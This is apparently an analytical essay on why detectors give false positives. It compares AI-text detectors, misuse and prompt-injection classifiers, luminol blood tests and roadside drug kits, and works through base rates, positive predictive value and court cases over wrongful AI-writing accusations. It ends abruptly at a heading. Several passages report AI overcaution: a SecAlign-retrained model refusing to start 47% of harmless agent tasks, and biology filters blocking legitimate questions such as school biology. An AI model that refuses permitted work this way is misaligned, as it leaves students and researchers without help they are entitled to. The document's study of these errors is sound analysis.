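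A question about mitochondria isn't dangerous enough in itself to justify blocking it. It is very unlikely to belong to a weapons project, and answering it would do little harm, since Opus 4.8 and any school textbook give the same answer. Weighing the harms of wrongly answering and wrongly blocking therefore supports a wide margin only while the developer has no better way to separate such questions from dangerous ones.

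Setting a threshold by the formula also requires reliable probabilities. Lek and colleagues found that many of the detectors they tested were overconfident. WildGuard, for instance, flagged only one of the harmless NotInject prompts with two trigger words, but gave it a 99% probability of being unsafe. A developer who used the formula would block that prompt under almost any weighting of false positives against missed unsafe prompts.

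False positives can do more harm than they first appear to. In July and August, the biology margin mostly affected people in medicine and the life sciences, the fields where Anthropic itself thinks AI could do the most good. The company still advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research or drug development. According to its help page, it charges for biology requests blocked before any answer appears in order to discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

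When an AI system works in several steps, one wrong refusal can also make the whole task fail. Li and Zhao gave language models 97 harmless office, banking and travel tasks, such as finding a quarterly report in a folder. The original Llama-3 refused to take the first step in 1% of the tasks, and the version retrained with SecAlign refused in 47%. After a refusal, the software prompted the model to try again, which often led to another refusal. The retrained model ran out of attempts on 36% of the tasks, compared with 13% for the original. Tests that count refusals one request at a time don't measure this effect.

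Fallbacks can also distort research on the models. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Claude Code recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log, not in the answer. Researchers who wanted to measure Fable 5 had to search those logs and separate out the tasks the weaker model had done.

At launch, Anthropic did not plan to tell users about one set of restrictions, on requests about developing advanced language models. It estimated that these would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After protests, the company apologised, told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and made the safeguard visible. It also warned that users might see more false positives as it refined its classifiers. People who don't know that a detector has flagged them can't report the error, so the developer loses one of its best sources of harmless examples for retraining.

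In professional biology, a legitimate researcher and a weapons developer can send the same request, so better reading of the text may not be enough to tell them apart. Anthropic has begun to use evidence about the user as well. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a programme through which life-science organisations can apply for verification and then use the company's most capable models for their own research. The page also mentions "account trust signals" as a way to block fewer legitimate requests. A student or independent researcher without a recognised employer may find it harder to provide such evidence.

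## Whether the forensic lesson predicts these errors

A chemist who knows how luminol works can suspect bleach before spraying any. The forensic comparison would be most useful if someone who knows how a text detector works could likewise name, in advance, the essays or requests that it will wrongly flag. The argument that this is possible has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A cheap detector responds to a marker, not to the target.
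2. The marker, or something that mimics it, also occurs in harmless material.
3. Anyone who knows how the detector works can tell which harmless material that is.
4. So the detector's false positives will be systematic, and people can foresee them.

The conclusion claims that the errors are systematic and that they can be foreseen. Premises 1 and 2 are enough to support the first claim, because a detector that responds to the same marker every time will repeatedly flag harmless material containing that marker. The second claim also requires premise 3. The argument doesn't imply that false positives are common, because the marker may be rare in harmless material.

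Others have compared AI-text detectors with drug tests and forensic evidence to judge how far to trust a positive result, not to predict which texts a detector will get wrong. Penn (2024), in *Mind Readings*, argues that the acceptable false-positive rate is zero in drug testing and should also be zero for AI detectors when a student's place or a job is at stake. That standard suits the final result of a drug test better than the first screen, which laboratories expect to produce some false positives. Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's *AI Detection Tools and Academic Punishment* compares detector reports with the forensic evidence that criminal courts scrutinise before punishing anyone.

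### When an analogy supports a conclusion

The comparison between luminol and a language classifier can hold even though they have almost nothing physical in common. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines an analogy as a similarity in which different things share the same system of relations, whether or not the things themselves are alike. Here, the relations are between a target, its marker and the marker's other sources.

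A shared structure isn't enough to justify carrying a conclusion from one case to another, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as" relates swans in the same formal way as "is congruent with" relates line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that congruent line segments do too.

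The encyclopedia describes two conditions, proposed by the philosopher Paul Bartha, that rule out such cases. First, in the familiar case, the known similarity must be clearly connected to the further feature we want to infer. Second, there must be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference between the two cases.

Forensic chemistry meets the condition about the familiar case. Chemists can predict that bleach will make luminol glow because they know the rule by which the test responds and have a list of materials that satisfy it. It would therefore be a critical difference if nobody knew a detector's rule. Anyone can read the rule of a keyword list, but a trained classifier may not have a readable rule.

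Norton goes further in *The Material Theory of Induction*, arguing that no general rule separates good analogies from bad ones and that an analogy is only as good as some fact that covers both cases. When Galileo saw bright points on the moon ahead of the advancing sunlight, he inferred that they were mountain peaks, as on earth. According to Norton, this inference depended mainly on the fact that the moon, like the earth, is an uneven body lit from one side, and little on any other resemblance between them. Galileo could have compared the moon to a face turning towards a lantern instead.

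If Norton is right, premises 1 and 2 hardly depend on forensic science. Luminol and text detectors are both indirect tests, and any indirect test can react to other sources of its marker. Forensic science adds long experience of how this happens. Premise 3 is different because it depends on how much people know about each test.

Norton also describes an analogy whose limits engineers had to find by measurement. When a hot fluid flows through a cooler pipe, it loses momentum through friction and also loses heat. The Reynolds analogy, named after a nineteenth-century engineer, holds that the same mechanism carries both away, so that

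$$\frac{f}{8} = St$$

where $f$ measures the friction and $St$ the rate of heat transfer. The equation is useful because friction is much easier to measure than heat transfer. But measurements showed that it fails for smooth flow and for liquids in turbulent flow, and that it is only a rough approximation for gases in turbulent flow. The shared mechanism gave engineers a good reason to test the equation, but not to rely on it untested.

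### The marker and its other sources

Premise 1 is hard to dispute. Authorship and purpose are facts about how and why someone produced a text, so a detector that reads only the text must use something else as evidence of them. Doğan and Doğan (2026), in *From the Turing Test to AI detectors*, say that AI-text detectors don't evaluate meaning and rely mainly on surface features such as regularity of style. Misuse detectors have the same limitation, as when Latent Guard flagged an essay writer who wanted to "murder" an opening paragraph. The premise fails only when the user's question is about the text itself, as when an editor wants to find every page containing a certain word, because the marker and the target are then the same.

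Schnell gives premise 2 a precise form. Imagine that human writing and AI writing are two lotteries, each of which gives every possible text $x$ a certain probability, $P_H(x)$ or $P_A(x)$. Suppose also that half of all texts come from each, and that a perfect detector knows both sets of probabilities. It chooses the likelier source for each text, so it is wrong whenever the text came from the less likely one. Its average error is

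$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{x}\min\{P_H(x),\,P_A(x)\}$$

and no other detector that sees the same texts can do better. The sum measures the overlap between the two kinds of writing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector's only information is whether an essay is formal or chatty, and that 20% of human essays and 90% of AI essays are formal. The lowest possible average error is half the sum of the smaller percentage in each category, which is 20% for formal essays and 10% for chatty ones, giving 15%. Flagging every formal essay achieves this minimum, wrongly flagging 20% of the human essays and missing 10% of the AI ones. The wrongly flagged essays are all formal, so errors can be systematic even when no detector with the same information could do better.

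For misuse detectors, the overlap can be complete, as with the nurse and the poisoner who type the same question.

Premise 2 has exceptions. Some developers can add a watermark, a hidden statistical signal, to the text their models produce. If people almost never produce the signal by chance, a detector that looks for it will have few false positives on human writing. For other detectors, the overlap exists, but as Schnell points out, the formula doesn't show which texts are in it. Someone has to check, which is a reason for caution about premise 3.

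### Why the mechanism does not settle the result

Even in chemistry, premise 3 has only partial support. When Tobe and colleagues compared six blood tests, copper and iron salts set off all six, but bleach and horseradish each set off at most half, and luminol didn't react to dried bleach. A chemist who knew the mechanism might have expected all four substances to set off every test. The mechanism was enough to identify which substances could cause false positives, but whether they did also depended on drying time and the test's recipe.

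Forecasts about predictability detectors have a similar record. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT simplify the vocabulary of American essays, detectors flagged far more of them, as the mechanism implies. Widely copied texts should also score as AI, and some reportedly do. Penn tried several detectors on the US Declaration of Independence, and one rated it 97% AI-generated. The Harvard Undergraduate Law Review article reports that ZeroGPT gave George W. Bush's 2001 inaugural address a rating of 83%. These are single documents, though, and Penn gives only one detector's score.

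Other results would have surprised a forecaster. Human editing made Fast-DetectGPT flag more of the same manuscripts and MAGE flag fewer. GPTZero uses perplexity but flagged none of Epoch AI's scientific passages, even though scientific prose is full of standard phrases. Predictability can explain, after the fact, why a detector flags a learner's simple sentences and also why it flags a journalist's polished ones, so it isn't much help in forecasting which texts a detector will flag.

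Trained classifiers are also prone to what machine-learning researchers call shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails in more demanding conditions. One image classifier recognised cows on grass but failed on cows elsewhere, because it had learned to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Another detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on those from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and used the pneumonia rate there to make its predictions.

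Geirhos and colleagues show how this happens with a small network they trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Judging by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels would each have worked, since the moons were also smaller. The network learned to use location, so when the shapes appeared in other positions, it did no better than guessing.

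New test pictures with the original layout couldn't have revealed this, because all three rules give the right answer on them. Knowing the network's design would have helped a little, because another common type of network cannot learn a rule based on location. But people who judge by shape would probably have expected the network to do the same.

Some shortcuts are easy to guess by looking at the training data, but others are image patterns almost invisible to the human eye. Geirhos and colleagues also warn that collecting much more data doesn't remove the problem, because large datasets contain accidental regularities too.

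Pudasaini and colleagues found a similar problem in text. They trained detectors on two collections of texts, starting with the same 38 properties and keeping the 30 most useful for each. In the collection of essays, news and fiction, the most influential property was how varied a text was in its use of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. In the broader collection, which included Wikipedia and Reddit, it was the number of paragraphs, followed by how far a program could compress the text.

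A forecaster might have tried to guess these markers by comparing the average human and AI text in each collection. In the broader collection, this would have worked for paragraphs. Human texts averaged 7.1 and AI texts 3.8, the largest relative gap among the properties that Pudasaini and colleagues list. It wouldn't have worked for compression, where the averages differed by less than 10%. In the other collection, the largest gap was in grammatical mistakes, with 14.1 in the average human text and 6.4 in the average AI text. Yet the averages for the most influential property, variety in parts of speech, differed by only about 6%. (Averages are a crude guide, because they ignore how much the texts vary and how the properties work together.)

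The errors were still highly systematic. One detector trained on the broader collection wrongly flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human texts, or 74%. These texts had a median of one paragraph and averaged 221 words, compared with 17 paragraphs and 421 words for the human texts it classified correctly. Pudasaini and colleagues found these patterns after the errors had occurred, using SHAP, a method that divides a detector's score among the properties that contributed to it. The results support the claim that false positives are systematic, but they don't show that people can foresee them.

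Analyzing a detector's errors after they occur can make later ones predictable. Someone who has seen the SHAP results can expect the same detector to flag a short human text with no paragraph breaks. The writer of that text is unlikely to have seen such an analysis. Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, reports that writers who say a detector wrongly flagged them don't know what triggered the result.

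Premise 3 should therefore be weakened to the claim that knowing how a detector works suggests which harmless material to test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between a hypothesis that is plausible enough to investigate and one that is probable to some degree. For most text detectors, the forensic comparison supports forecasts only in the first sense. It can justify testing a detector on learners' essays or questions about poison, but it can't supply the false-positive rate.

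### How classifiers differ from reagents

One objection to the comparison is that a reagent is fixed, so luminol will keep reacting to copper, whereas developers can retrain a classifier on its own mistakes. Pangram's hard-negative mining, for example, is meant to remove the kind of error that a forecaster might identify.

But retraining can correct only the kinds of error that developers have found, and similar errors may remain elsewhere, as InjecGuard's false positives on questions about shares and films show. Reagents also come in different versions, such as luminol and Bluestar. Because classifiers change, a forecast about one should name the version, and it may soon be out of date. The forecast is still useful if it goes out of date because the developer used it to correct the error.

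A more damaging objection is that a trained model combines many weak markers, so nobody can list what sets it off the way a chemist lists oxidisers. Suppose a detector checks a text for ten properties and flags it if at least eight are present. There are 56 combinations that lead to a flag. If it checks for 30 properties and requires at least 24, there are 768,212. Real classifiers are more complicated, because they give the properties different weights and may use hundreds of numerical features that have no names.

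The best reply is that chemists didn't work out their whole list from theory either. Creamer and colleagues tested luminol on 250 substances to find out which made it glow. Researchers can likewise test a classifier on many harmless texts and then change one feature at a time. Li and colleagues did this when they removed trigger words from harmless prompts and compared the results. This reply is a good reason to test, but anyone who makes it largely gives up premise 3, since testers learn which material causes errors from the results and not from the mechanism. Testers also have far more possible texts to choose from than Creamer and colleagues had household substances.

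Unlike copper, language and its users also change. The University of Kentucky warns in its guidance that AI detectors become more or less effective as companies release, alter and retire their models, often in much less than a semester. Schnell similarly argues that human writing has no single distribution, because a schoolchild in an exam and a novelist on a fifteenth draft write differently. AI writing has no single distribution either, and both shift as people adapt to AI tools and the tools themselves change.

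Forecasts about which groups detectors will wrongly flag may not hold as detectors change. Seven detectors wrongly flagged many learners of English in 2023, but a detector released next year may not. A forecast based on the marker, predictable wording, should last longer. As long as a detector treats predictable wording as sufficient evidence of AI, it will wrongly flag people who write predictably. Someone still has to find out who those people are, and the answer may change over time and vary by language and kind of assignment.

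The remaining objection is that people disagree about what counts as "misuse" or "AI-written", whereas whether a stain contains blood is a physical fact. Schnell borrows from measurement science the idea of a measurand, the quantity people must specify before they can evaluate a way of measuring it. "AI-written" could mean that a machine supplied some of the words, most of them, or the main argument, or that the writer couldn't have produced the work without it. Whoever labels the training examples has to choose a definition, and the detector learns to reproduce those labels even if a teacher defines the term differently.

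When people disagree about what a detector should catch, false positives are harder to count, but we can still predict what it will flag. One can forecast that it will flag many human drafts polished by a chatbot, and leave each university to decide whether those flags are errors. Forensic scientists sometimes face the same problem, as when a saliva test correctly detects saliva that didn't come from oral sex.

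Of the four objections, the one about combinations of weak markers weakens the argument most, because if nobody knows which combinations of properties a classifier uses, it may be impossible to forecast its errors. Retraining and changes in language only limit how long a forecast remains true, and disputed definitions only affect which flags count as errors.

### Three hard cases

A keyword list's errors are the easiest to predict because the list itself is the rule. If "kill" is on it, a programmer who asks how to kill a frozen process will trigger a flag. Only the frequency of the errors is unknown, since it depends on how often people use the listed words harmlessly. The forensic comparison is less useful here because anyone can predict these errors by reading the list, without knowing about luminol.

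Forecasts are weaker for detectors that measure perplexity or compare embeddings. Their designers chose a marker that people can describe, so we can reasonably suspect that perplexity detectors will wrongly flag formulaic prose and that embedding detectors will wrongly flag professional questions about dangerous subjects. But the threshold, the underlying language model and any additional evidence can change the result. We can predict which texts are likely to score higher than others, but not how many will be flagged.

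The argument is least useful for a classifier with no known false positives. Pangram flagged no human passages in Epoch AI's test, and none in Jabarian and Imas's at a threshold of 0.5. One could still claim that Pangram must make errors somewhere and that they will cluster. No finite test could refute that claim, and it is useful only if someone can specify in advance which type of text to check.

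Brinsa (2026), in *Moby-Dick Failed the AI Test or the Test Failed Moby-Dick*, describes what may be a large cluster of errors by Pangram. Brinsa couldn't submit the whole novel to Pangram at once, so tested it in blocks, and Pangram attributed 44% of the book to AI. The result covers only one book and is hard to reconcile with Pangram's clean record on Jabarian and Imas's excerpts from older novels. It may depend on the version of Pangram or on how the text was divided.

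Even if the result is right, few people looking for an example of formulaic prose would have chosen *Moby-Dick*. The novel is all over the web, so its text may be predictable to a language model, or the classifier may have been trained on too little nineteenth-century prose. Either explanation could be correct, but neither counts as a successful forecast, because both were suggested after the result was known. To test one, a researcher would have to use it to choose other books and predict their results before running the detector on them.

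Knowing what such a classifier was trained on can make the forecast slightly more informative. Hard-negative mining works only on texts that the developers have collected, so a tester could start with kinds of human writing missing from that collection. Errors on those kinds of writing may have escaped notice, and the tester can look for them without knowing which markers the classifier uses.

A filter that over-blocks on purpose is the opposite case. Anyone who knew Anthropic's launch policy on biology for Claude Fable 5 could have predicted that the filter would stop a pupil's question about mitochondria, because Anthropic had decided to accept such false positives. These predictions weren't perfect, since Fable 5 sometimes answered "What is DNA?" After Anthropic narrowed the restrictions in August, a reader of the policy could still predict fallbacks on legitimate virology, but not which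 permitted questions the new classifier would stop by mistake.

Forecasts may become less useful as detectors improve, because developers can make the same forecasts. If they expect a detector to flag formal essays or questions about frozen processes, they can add suitable examples and retrain it, or accept the errors for the sake of caution. The unintended errors that remain in a well-tested classifier are then likely to be ones its developers didn't foresee.

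## What a flag shows and what may follow from it

A teacher or moderator who receives a flag usually can't tell whether it is an error that the detector's developers didn't foresee. But how often such flags are right can still be estimated from the detector's sensitivity, its false-positive rate and the base rate. The base rate often matters most.

### How often a flag is right

In a hypothetical example, students hand in 10,000 essays, and AI wrote 500 (5%) of them. A detector that catches 99% of AI essays flags 495 of these. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags 95 of the 9,500 human essays. Of the 590 flags, 495 are correct, so the positive predictive value is about 84%.

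The general formula is a form of Bayes' rule. If $b$ is the base rate, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

The top is the share of all items that the detector flags correctly, and the bottom is the share that it flags at all.

A misuse detector might catch 95% of attempts and wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless requests. If one request in 100,000 is an attempt at misuse, 10 million requests include 100 attempts. The detector would flag 95 of them, along with about 10,000 harmless requests, so only about 1% of its flags would be correct.

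The misuse detector's false-positive rate is ten times lower than the essay detector's, yet its flags are much less often right, because attempts at misuse are so rare. Writing the rule in odds separates the two influences:

$$\frac{\text{PPV}}{1-\text{PPV}} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{s}{f}$$

A flag multiplies the odds by $s/f$, which is 99 for the essay detector and 950 for the misuse detector. The odds that AI wrote the essay rise from 1:19 to about 5:1. The odds of misuse rise from about 1:100,000 to about 1:100, which is a good reason to look more closely at the request, but the sender is still almost certainly innocent.

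Schnell shows the same effect with a detector that has a sensitivity and a specificity of 95%. If 1% of essays are AI-written, only about 16% of the detector's flags are correct. If half of the essays are AI-written, 95% of the flags are correct. The base rate also affects how a teacher should read a detector's percentage. Suppose "98% AI-generated" is a probability, but the developers calibrated it on a collection with equal numbers of human and AI essays. Odds of 98 to 2 in that collection mean that the essay's wording multiplies the prior odds of AI authorship by 49. The probability that AI wrote the essay is then 72% in a class where AI wrote 5% of the essays, and 33% where it wrote 1%.

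Most of a poor detector's flags can fall on honest writers even when AI writing is fairly common. Ozaman, who tested free detectors on Kazakh text, estimates that if AI wrote 5% of submissions, 93% of one detector's flags and 97% of another's would be wrong. The second detector flags a larger share of human passages than of AI passages, so a flag from it would lower the probability of AI authorship from 5% to about 3%.

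These calculations treat every writer alike, but false positives cluster. Suppose 4% of the students write in a style that the essay detector often mistakes for AI, with a false-positive rate of 20%, while the rate for everyone else is 0.2%. The overall rate is still about 1%. In 10,000 essays, with the same 5% AI-written in both groups, the results are:

| | Correct flags | False flags | Positive predictive value |
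|---|---|---|---|
| The 4% with the unlucky style | 20 | 76 | 21% |
| Everyone else | 475 | 18 | 96% |

A teacher who knows only the overall figure of 84% will trust a flag on one of the 4% far too much, and a flag on anyone else slightly too little.

### Whether a second detector helps

An obvious response to a doubtful flag is to run another detector, but how much this helps depends on whether the two make the same errors. Their errors are independent if the second is no more likely to flag harmless requests that the first flagged than other harmless requests.

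In the misuse example, suppose a second detector, as good as the first, checks the 10,095 flagged requests. It flags about 90 of the 95 attempts. If its errors are independent, it also flags 0.1% of the 10,000 harmless requests, or 10. The positive predictive value then rises from 1% to 90%. The table shows what happens if the second detector repeats some of the first one's errors.

| Errors repeated | Attempts flagged twice | Harmless requests flagged twice | Positive predictive value |
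|---|---|---|---|
| Only by chance | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 1% | 90 | about 110 | 45% |
| 10% | 90 | about 1,010 | 8% |
| 50% | 90 | about 5,000 | 2% |

The second opinion loses half its value if the second detector repeats just one in a hundred of the first detector's errors. The second detector's false-positive rate over all harmless requests could be 0.1% in every row, so its published rate cannot be used to tell which row applies. That requires running both detectors on the same harmless material and counting the items that both flag.

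Shared errors matter less when the target is common. In the essay example, a second detector that repeated half of the first one's errors would still raise the positive predictive value from 84% to 91%.

The TOEFL essays in Liang and colleagues' study show how much detectors' errors can overlap. The seven detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays on average. If their errors had been independent, the expected share flagged by all seven would be the product of their seven rates. That product is largest when the rates are equal, so it could be at most $0.613^7$, or about 3.3%, which is three of the 91 essays. All seven detectors flagged 18. Seven flags on one of those essays might have seemed like proof to a teacher, but they would have been as misleading as six positive blood tests on a copper stain, because the detectors were largely reacting to the same predictable wording.

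Requiring two detectors that work differently to agree can reduce false positives much more. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran two detectors on about 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, nearly all of which people must have written. One was an open version of Pangram, a trained classifier, and the other was Binoculars, which uses word probabilities. Both detectors flagged 5,278 of the pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their flags were independent. Requiring both flags would have cut the false-positive rate to about 0.3%.

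That result is an average over many kinds of page. Open Pangram made fewer false positives than Binoculars on government and university sites but more on commercial ones, so the average could hide errors that the two detectors share within one kind of writing. Detectors with different product names are also not necessarily independent. Visokay and colleagues found that the commercial Pangram 4's errors were too closely tied to the open version's for the two to count as separate readings.

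A second flag on the same person, like a flag from a second, similar detector, may repeat the first error. A detector that reacts to a student's style will tend to react to the next essay too, and a misuse detector will likewise flag a toxicologist's account week after week. Anyone who treats each flag as independent evidence will become more confident in the same mistake.

Developers sometimes combine two detectors to catch more AI text, flagging a text if either one does. Ozaman built a Kazakh detector this way. It flagged 0.9% of human passages and 85% of the text from AI models included in its training data, although Ozaman chose its settings knowing the test results. Such a combination is a better screening test, but a flag may come from only one of the two detectors.

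### The count of roadside drug tests

Roadside drug tests show what can happen when people treat a presumptive result as proof. An American police officer puts suspicious powder into a pouch of chemicals and compares the resulting colour with a chart. The chemicals react with groups of atoms found in both illegal drugs and legal products. Duke Law's *False Positive* explains that cobalt thiocyanate, the most common reagent, turns blue with cocaine and with more than 80 other compounds. Manufacturers print on the packaging that a laboratory must confirm the result.

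*Guilty until Proven Innocent* (Miller, Heaton and Sturges, 2023), from the University of Pennsylvania's Quattrone Center, estimates how many people these tests affect. The researchers used FBI data for 2010 to 2019 to calculate that US police make about 1.55 million drug arrests a year. They also asked police departments how often their drug arrests involve a field test. The average answer was 49.9%, excluding departments with electronic devices. Applying that share to all drug arrests gives about 773,000 arrests a year involving colour tests.

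Miller and colleagues found it harder to estimate how often a laboratory finds no illegal drug after a positive field test, because police keep the field results and laboratories keep their own. Instead, they used the share with no controlled substance among all suspected drugs sent to laboratories. Figures from seven sources ranged from 1.3% in Wyoming to 6.6% in Virginia and averaged 3.7%. Applying that average to the 773,000 arrests gives an estimate of about 28,800 people a year whom a test implicated although they had no illegal drugs.

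The 3.7% includes samples that no officer had field-tested, which could make it too high or too low. It also leaves out the many samples that never reach a laboratory. Applying Wyoming's figure nationally would give about 10,000 people, and applying Virginia's would give about 51,000. The number is best read only as tens of thousands.

The figure also includes all arrests that involved a test, not only those caused by one. In the same survey, only 15 of 63 departments that use field tests said officers usually run them before an arrest or citation. At most of the others, officers run them afterwards but before charges. Some of the 28,800 would therefore have been arrested anyway, though the positive result could still have led to a charge or a guilty plea.

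The higher "false positive rates" in the Quattrone report, from 15% to 38%, are not false-positive rates in the statistical sense. The lowest comes from an audit of 42 cases by police in Savannah, Georgia:

| | Drug present | No drug |
|---|---|---|
| Positive field test | 33 | 6 |
| Negative field test | 3 | 0 |

The 15% is the share of positive results that were wrong (6 out of 39), or one minus the positive predictive value. The false-positive rate comes from the right-hand column, where all six drug-free samples tested positive, so it is 100%. That figure isn't a fair estimate either, because a harmless powder that tests negative may never lead to a case that anyone could audit. Yan writes in *These common drug tests lead to tens of thousands of wrongful arrests* that the researchers believe the true rate is 15% to 38%, but Miller and colleagues write repeatedly that nobody knows it.

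The 38% comes from Massachusetts prisons, where staff were testing for synthetic cannabinoids. The share of positive results that are wrong depends on the base rate as well as the kit. A roadside officer tests powder that already looks suspicious, while a prison mailroom may test many innocent letters, so a positive result from the same kit would be wrong more often in the mailroom.

### Guilty pleas before laboratory results

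A person can plead guilty after a false positive before any laboratory has checked the result. Supporters of the tests argue that errors do little harm because the results are preliminary and prosecutors need laboratory evidence at trial. All 18 prosecutors' offices that answered the Quattrone survey required a laboratory test before trial, but 16 of them let people plead guilty without one, and about 95% of American criminal cases end in a plea.

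According to Duke Law, an innocent person who cannot afford bail may plead guilty and go home that day rather than wait weeks or months in jail for the laboratory result. In Harris County, Texas, 212 people pleaded guilty to drug offences before a laboratory found no controlled substance in their samples. They pleaded guilty an average of four days after arrest, compared with 22 days for people who did have drugs.

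A plea can also prevent anyone from discovering the error. In a 2019 survey of laboratories that Miller and colleagues cite, 46% said they didn't test a sample once the defendant had pleaded guilty. This is one reason the true error rate is unknown. Similarly, if a student accepts a light penalty to end the matter, the university may never learn whether the detector was wrong.

Holly Bennett, a hospital patient in Colorado, refused to plead guilty after her crushed prescription Ritalin tested positive for cocaine. Yan reports that prosecutors pressed her to accept a plea in return for a six-month programme that would clear her record. Bennett offered to pay $500 for a laboratory test, but the state laboratory was so busy that it tested samples only in cases set for trial. Her case lasted 15 months, until the laboratory found no cocaine.

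Her case helped to bring about Colorado's *House Bill 26-1020*, which became law on 26 March 2026. Colorado General Assembly's *Colorimetric Field Drug Tests in Drug Possessions* (2026) records a House vote of 65 to 0. The law made two main changes for cases involving a colour test done outside a laboratory. If the only suspected offence is the lowest level of drug possession, officers must issue a summons instead of making an arrest. Before accepting a guilty plea to possession, including some more serious charges, a judge must warn the defendant that these tests give false positives and are inadmissible in court. The judge must also tell the defendant that they may plead not guilty and request a test by an accredited laboratory.

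The change to arrests would not have helped Bennett, because the officer only gave her a ticket. The warning might have helped, because it would have told her that she could ask for a laboratory test. But the law doesn't set a deadline for the test or specify who pays for it, and a person can still plead guilty without a test. Miller and colleagues had proposed a stronger rule, under which every such plea would depend on a laboratory test and the defendant could withdraw the plea if the test found no drug.

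North Carolina is considering a different solution, which is to offer a second test within hours. Under a proposed pilot described by Duke Law, a driver whose powder tests positive could choose to go to a police substation, where an electronic device would identify the substance. If the device found no drug, police would release the driver without charges. Police there already handle drunk driving this way, with a rough breath test at the roadside and a more accurate one at the station.

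The device is a useful second test because it identifies the compound itself, while the pouch reacts to a feature that many compounds share. The device costs $24,000 or more and a pouch costs $2 to $10, but police need the device only for samples that the pouch has flagged. A second check on text can likewise be limited to what the first detector flags. The misuse detector in the earlier example flags about one request in 1,000, so a second check that costs 1,000 times as much per request as the detector would only double the total cost.

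### What can confirm a flag on text

Ordinary prose has no equivalent of the electronic device. A slower or larger detector may make fewer mistakes, but it can still use only the finished words to infer who wrote them. Schnell therefore recommends collecting new evidence instead of reanalysing the old.

Drafts and version history are the evidence most independent of the detector, because they record how someone produced the text. A student whose plain English sets off a perplexity detector will have equally plain drafts, but the record will show sentences appearing, moving and changing over several days. It can also show what a person and an AI each contributed, which a single label can't. Schnell's own paper began with a question to a chatbot, which suggested structures and wrote portions of early drafts. Schnell then rewrote most of the sections, so calling the paper either "human" or "AI"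 would be misleading. But a record of drafts can be incomplete or false, and the lack of one proves little, since many people write in programs that don't save versions.

An interview is also largely independent of the text's style. The teacher can ask why the student chose an example, or how the argument would change under a new assumption, and base each question on the previous answer. But this measures whether the student understands the essay, not whether the student wrote it. A student may understand an essay that AI wrote, and students who are nervous or speak English haltingly may badly explain an essay they wrote themselves. The second risk is serious because detectors have wrongly flagged learners of English, among others, and an interview could repeat that error for a different reason.

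Human review is not a fully independent check on a detector. Visokay and colleagues point out that people judge AI writing by simple signs such as em dashes, and a detector may have learned the same signs. A reviewer who has seen "98% AI-generated" is also likely to look for reasons to agree. Miller and colleagues note that good practice in forensic science is to keep laboratory analysts unaware of what the police already know about a case. A university could similarly reduce this bias by giving a reviewer the flagged essay among several unflagged ones, without the scores.

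To detect misuse, a slower model can check the whole conversation after a faster detector has flagged one message. The conversation may show that the person asking about a lethal dose has spent an hour discussing a hospital's medication charts. Because the slower model uses this extra evidence, its errors should be partly independent of the first detector's. They will be less independent if its developers trained it on the same labelled examples as the first detector, or gave it the same deliberately wide rules. More context can also mislead. The detectors that Lek and colleagues tested flagged safe answers more often after an unsafe question. If the conversation contains only a question that either a nurse or a poisoner could ask, only information about the person can help distinguish them.

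### Flags that became findings

A New York court case, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, shows how a flag can become a finding without any confirmation. According to Marber (2026), the detector Turnitin gave a first-year student's history essay an AI score of 100%. The student, Orion Newby, is autistic and had worked on the essay with a tutor from a university support programme. He denied using AI to write it and submitted results from two other detectors, which both put the chance of AI authorship at 0%.

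The professor reported the essay to the university's academic integrity officer, who found Newby responsible and ordered a plagiarism workshop. The professor later told Newby by email that he had expected the officer's team to consider the file and reach its own decision, but the system seemed to treat a student as responsible by default. When Newby appealed, the same officer rejected the appeal, writing that a group of faculty had found the professor's evidence and reasoning sufficient.

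In January 2026 the judge annulled the finding as "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered the university to clear Newby's record. Marber held that the professor's email undermined the accusation and that the officer had failed to consider the other detectors' results. Marber also held that Newby did not have the adviser that the university's rules promised, and that an appeal to the same person was not a meaningful appeal. The court did not decide who wrote the essay or how accurate Turnitin is. Newsday reports that the university, in its legal filings, called Turnitin reliable and accurate and argued that the professor had also relied on the essay's content and on ten years of grading experience.

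The two scores of 0% deserved consideration, but how much they count depends on how often those detectors miss AI text. If a detector misses half of all AI essays and clears 99% of human ones, a negative result only about halves the odds that AI wrote the essay. Johnston reports research showing that detectors can reach very different conclusions about the same text, so disagreement alone doesn't show which detector is wrong.

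The university's rules required a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that a violation was more likely than not. A flag with a positive predictive value of 84% would meet that standard on its own. But for a student with the unlucky style in the earlier example, the true figure was 21%. A committee that doesn't know which figure applies needs evidence about the particular student and essay, even if the detector is good on average.

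Wallace (2026), in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*, reports that another student, at the University of Houston-Downtown, overturned an F that followed an accusation of AI use. A successful appeal, like the Newby decision, does not prove that the student wrote the work. Human authorship is easier to prove for older text. Johnston describes a detector that reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had written a passage by the science blogger Janelle Shane from a 2019 book.

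### What universities and publishers require

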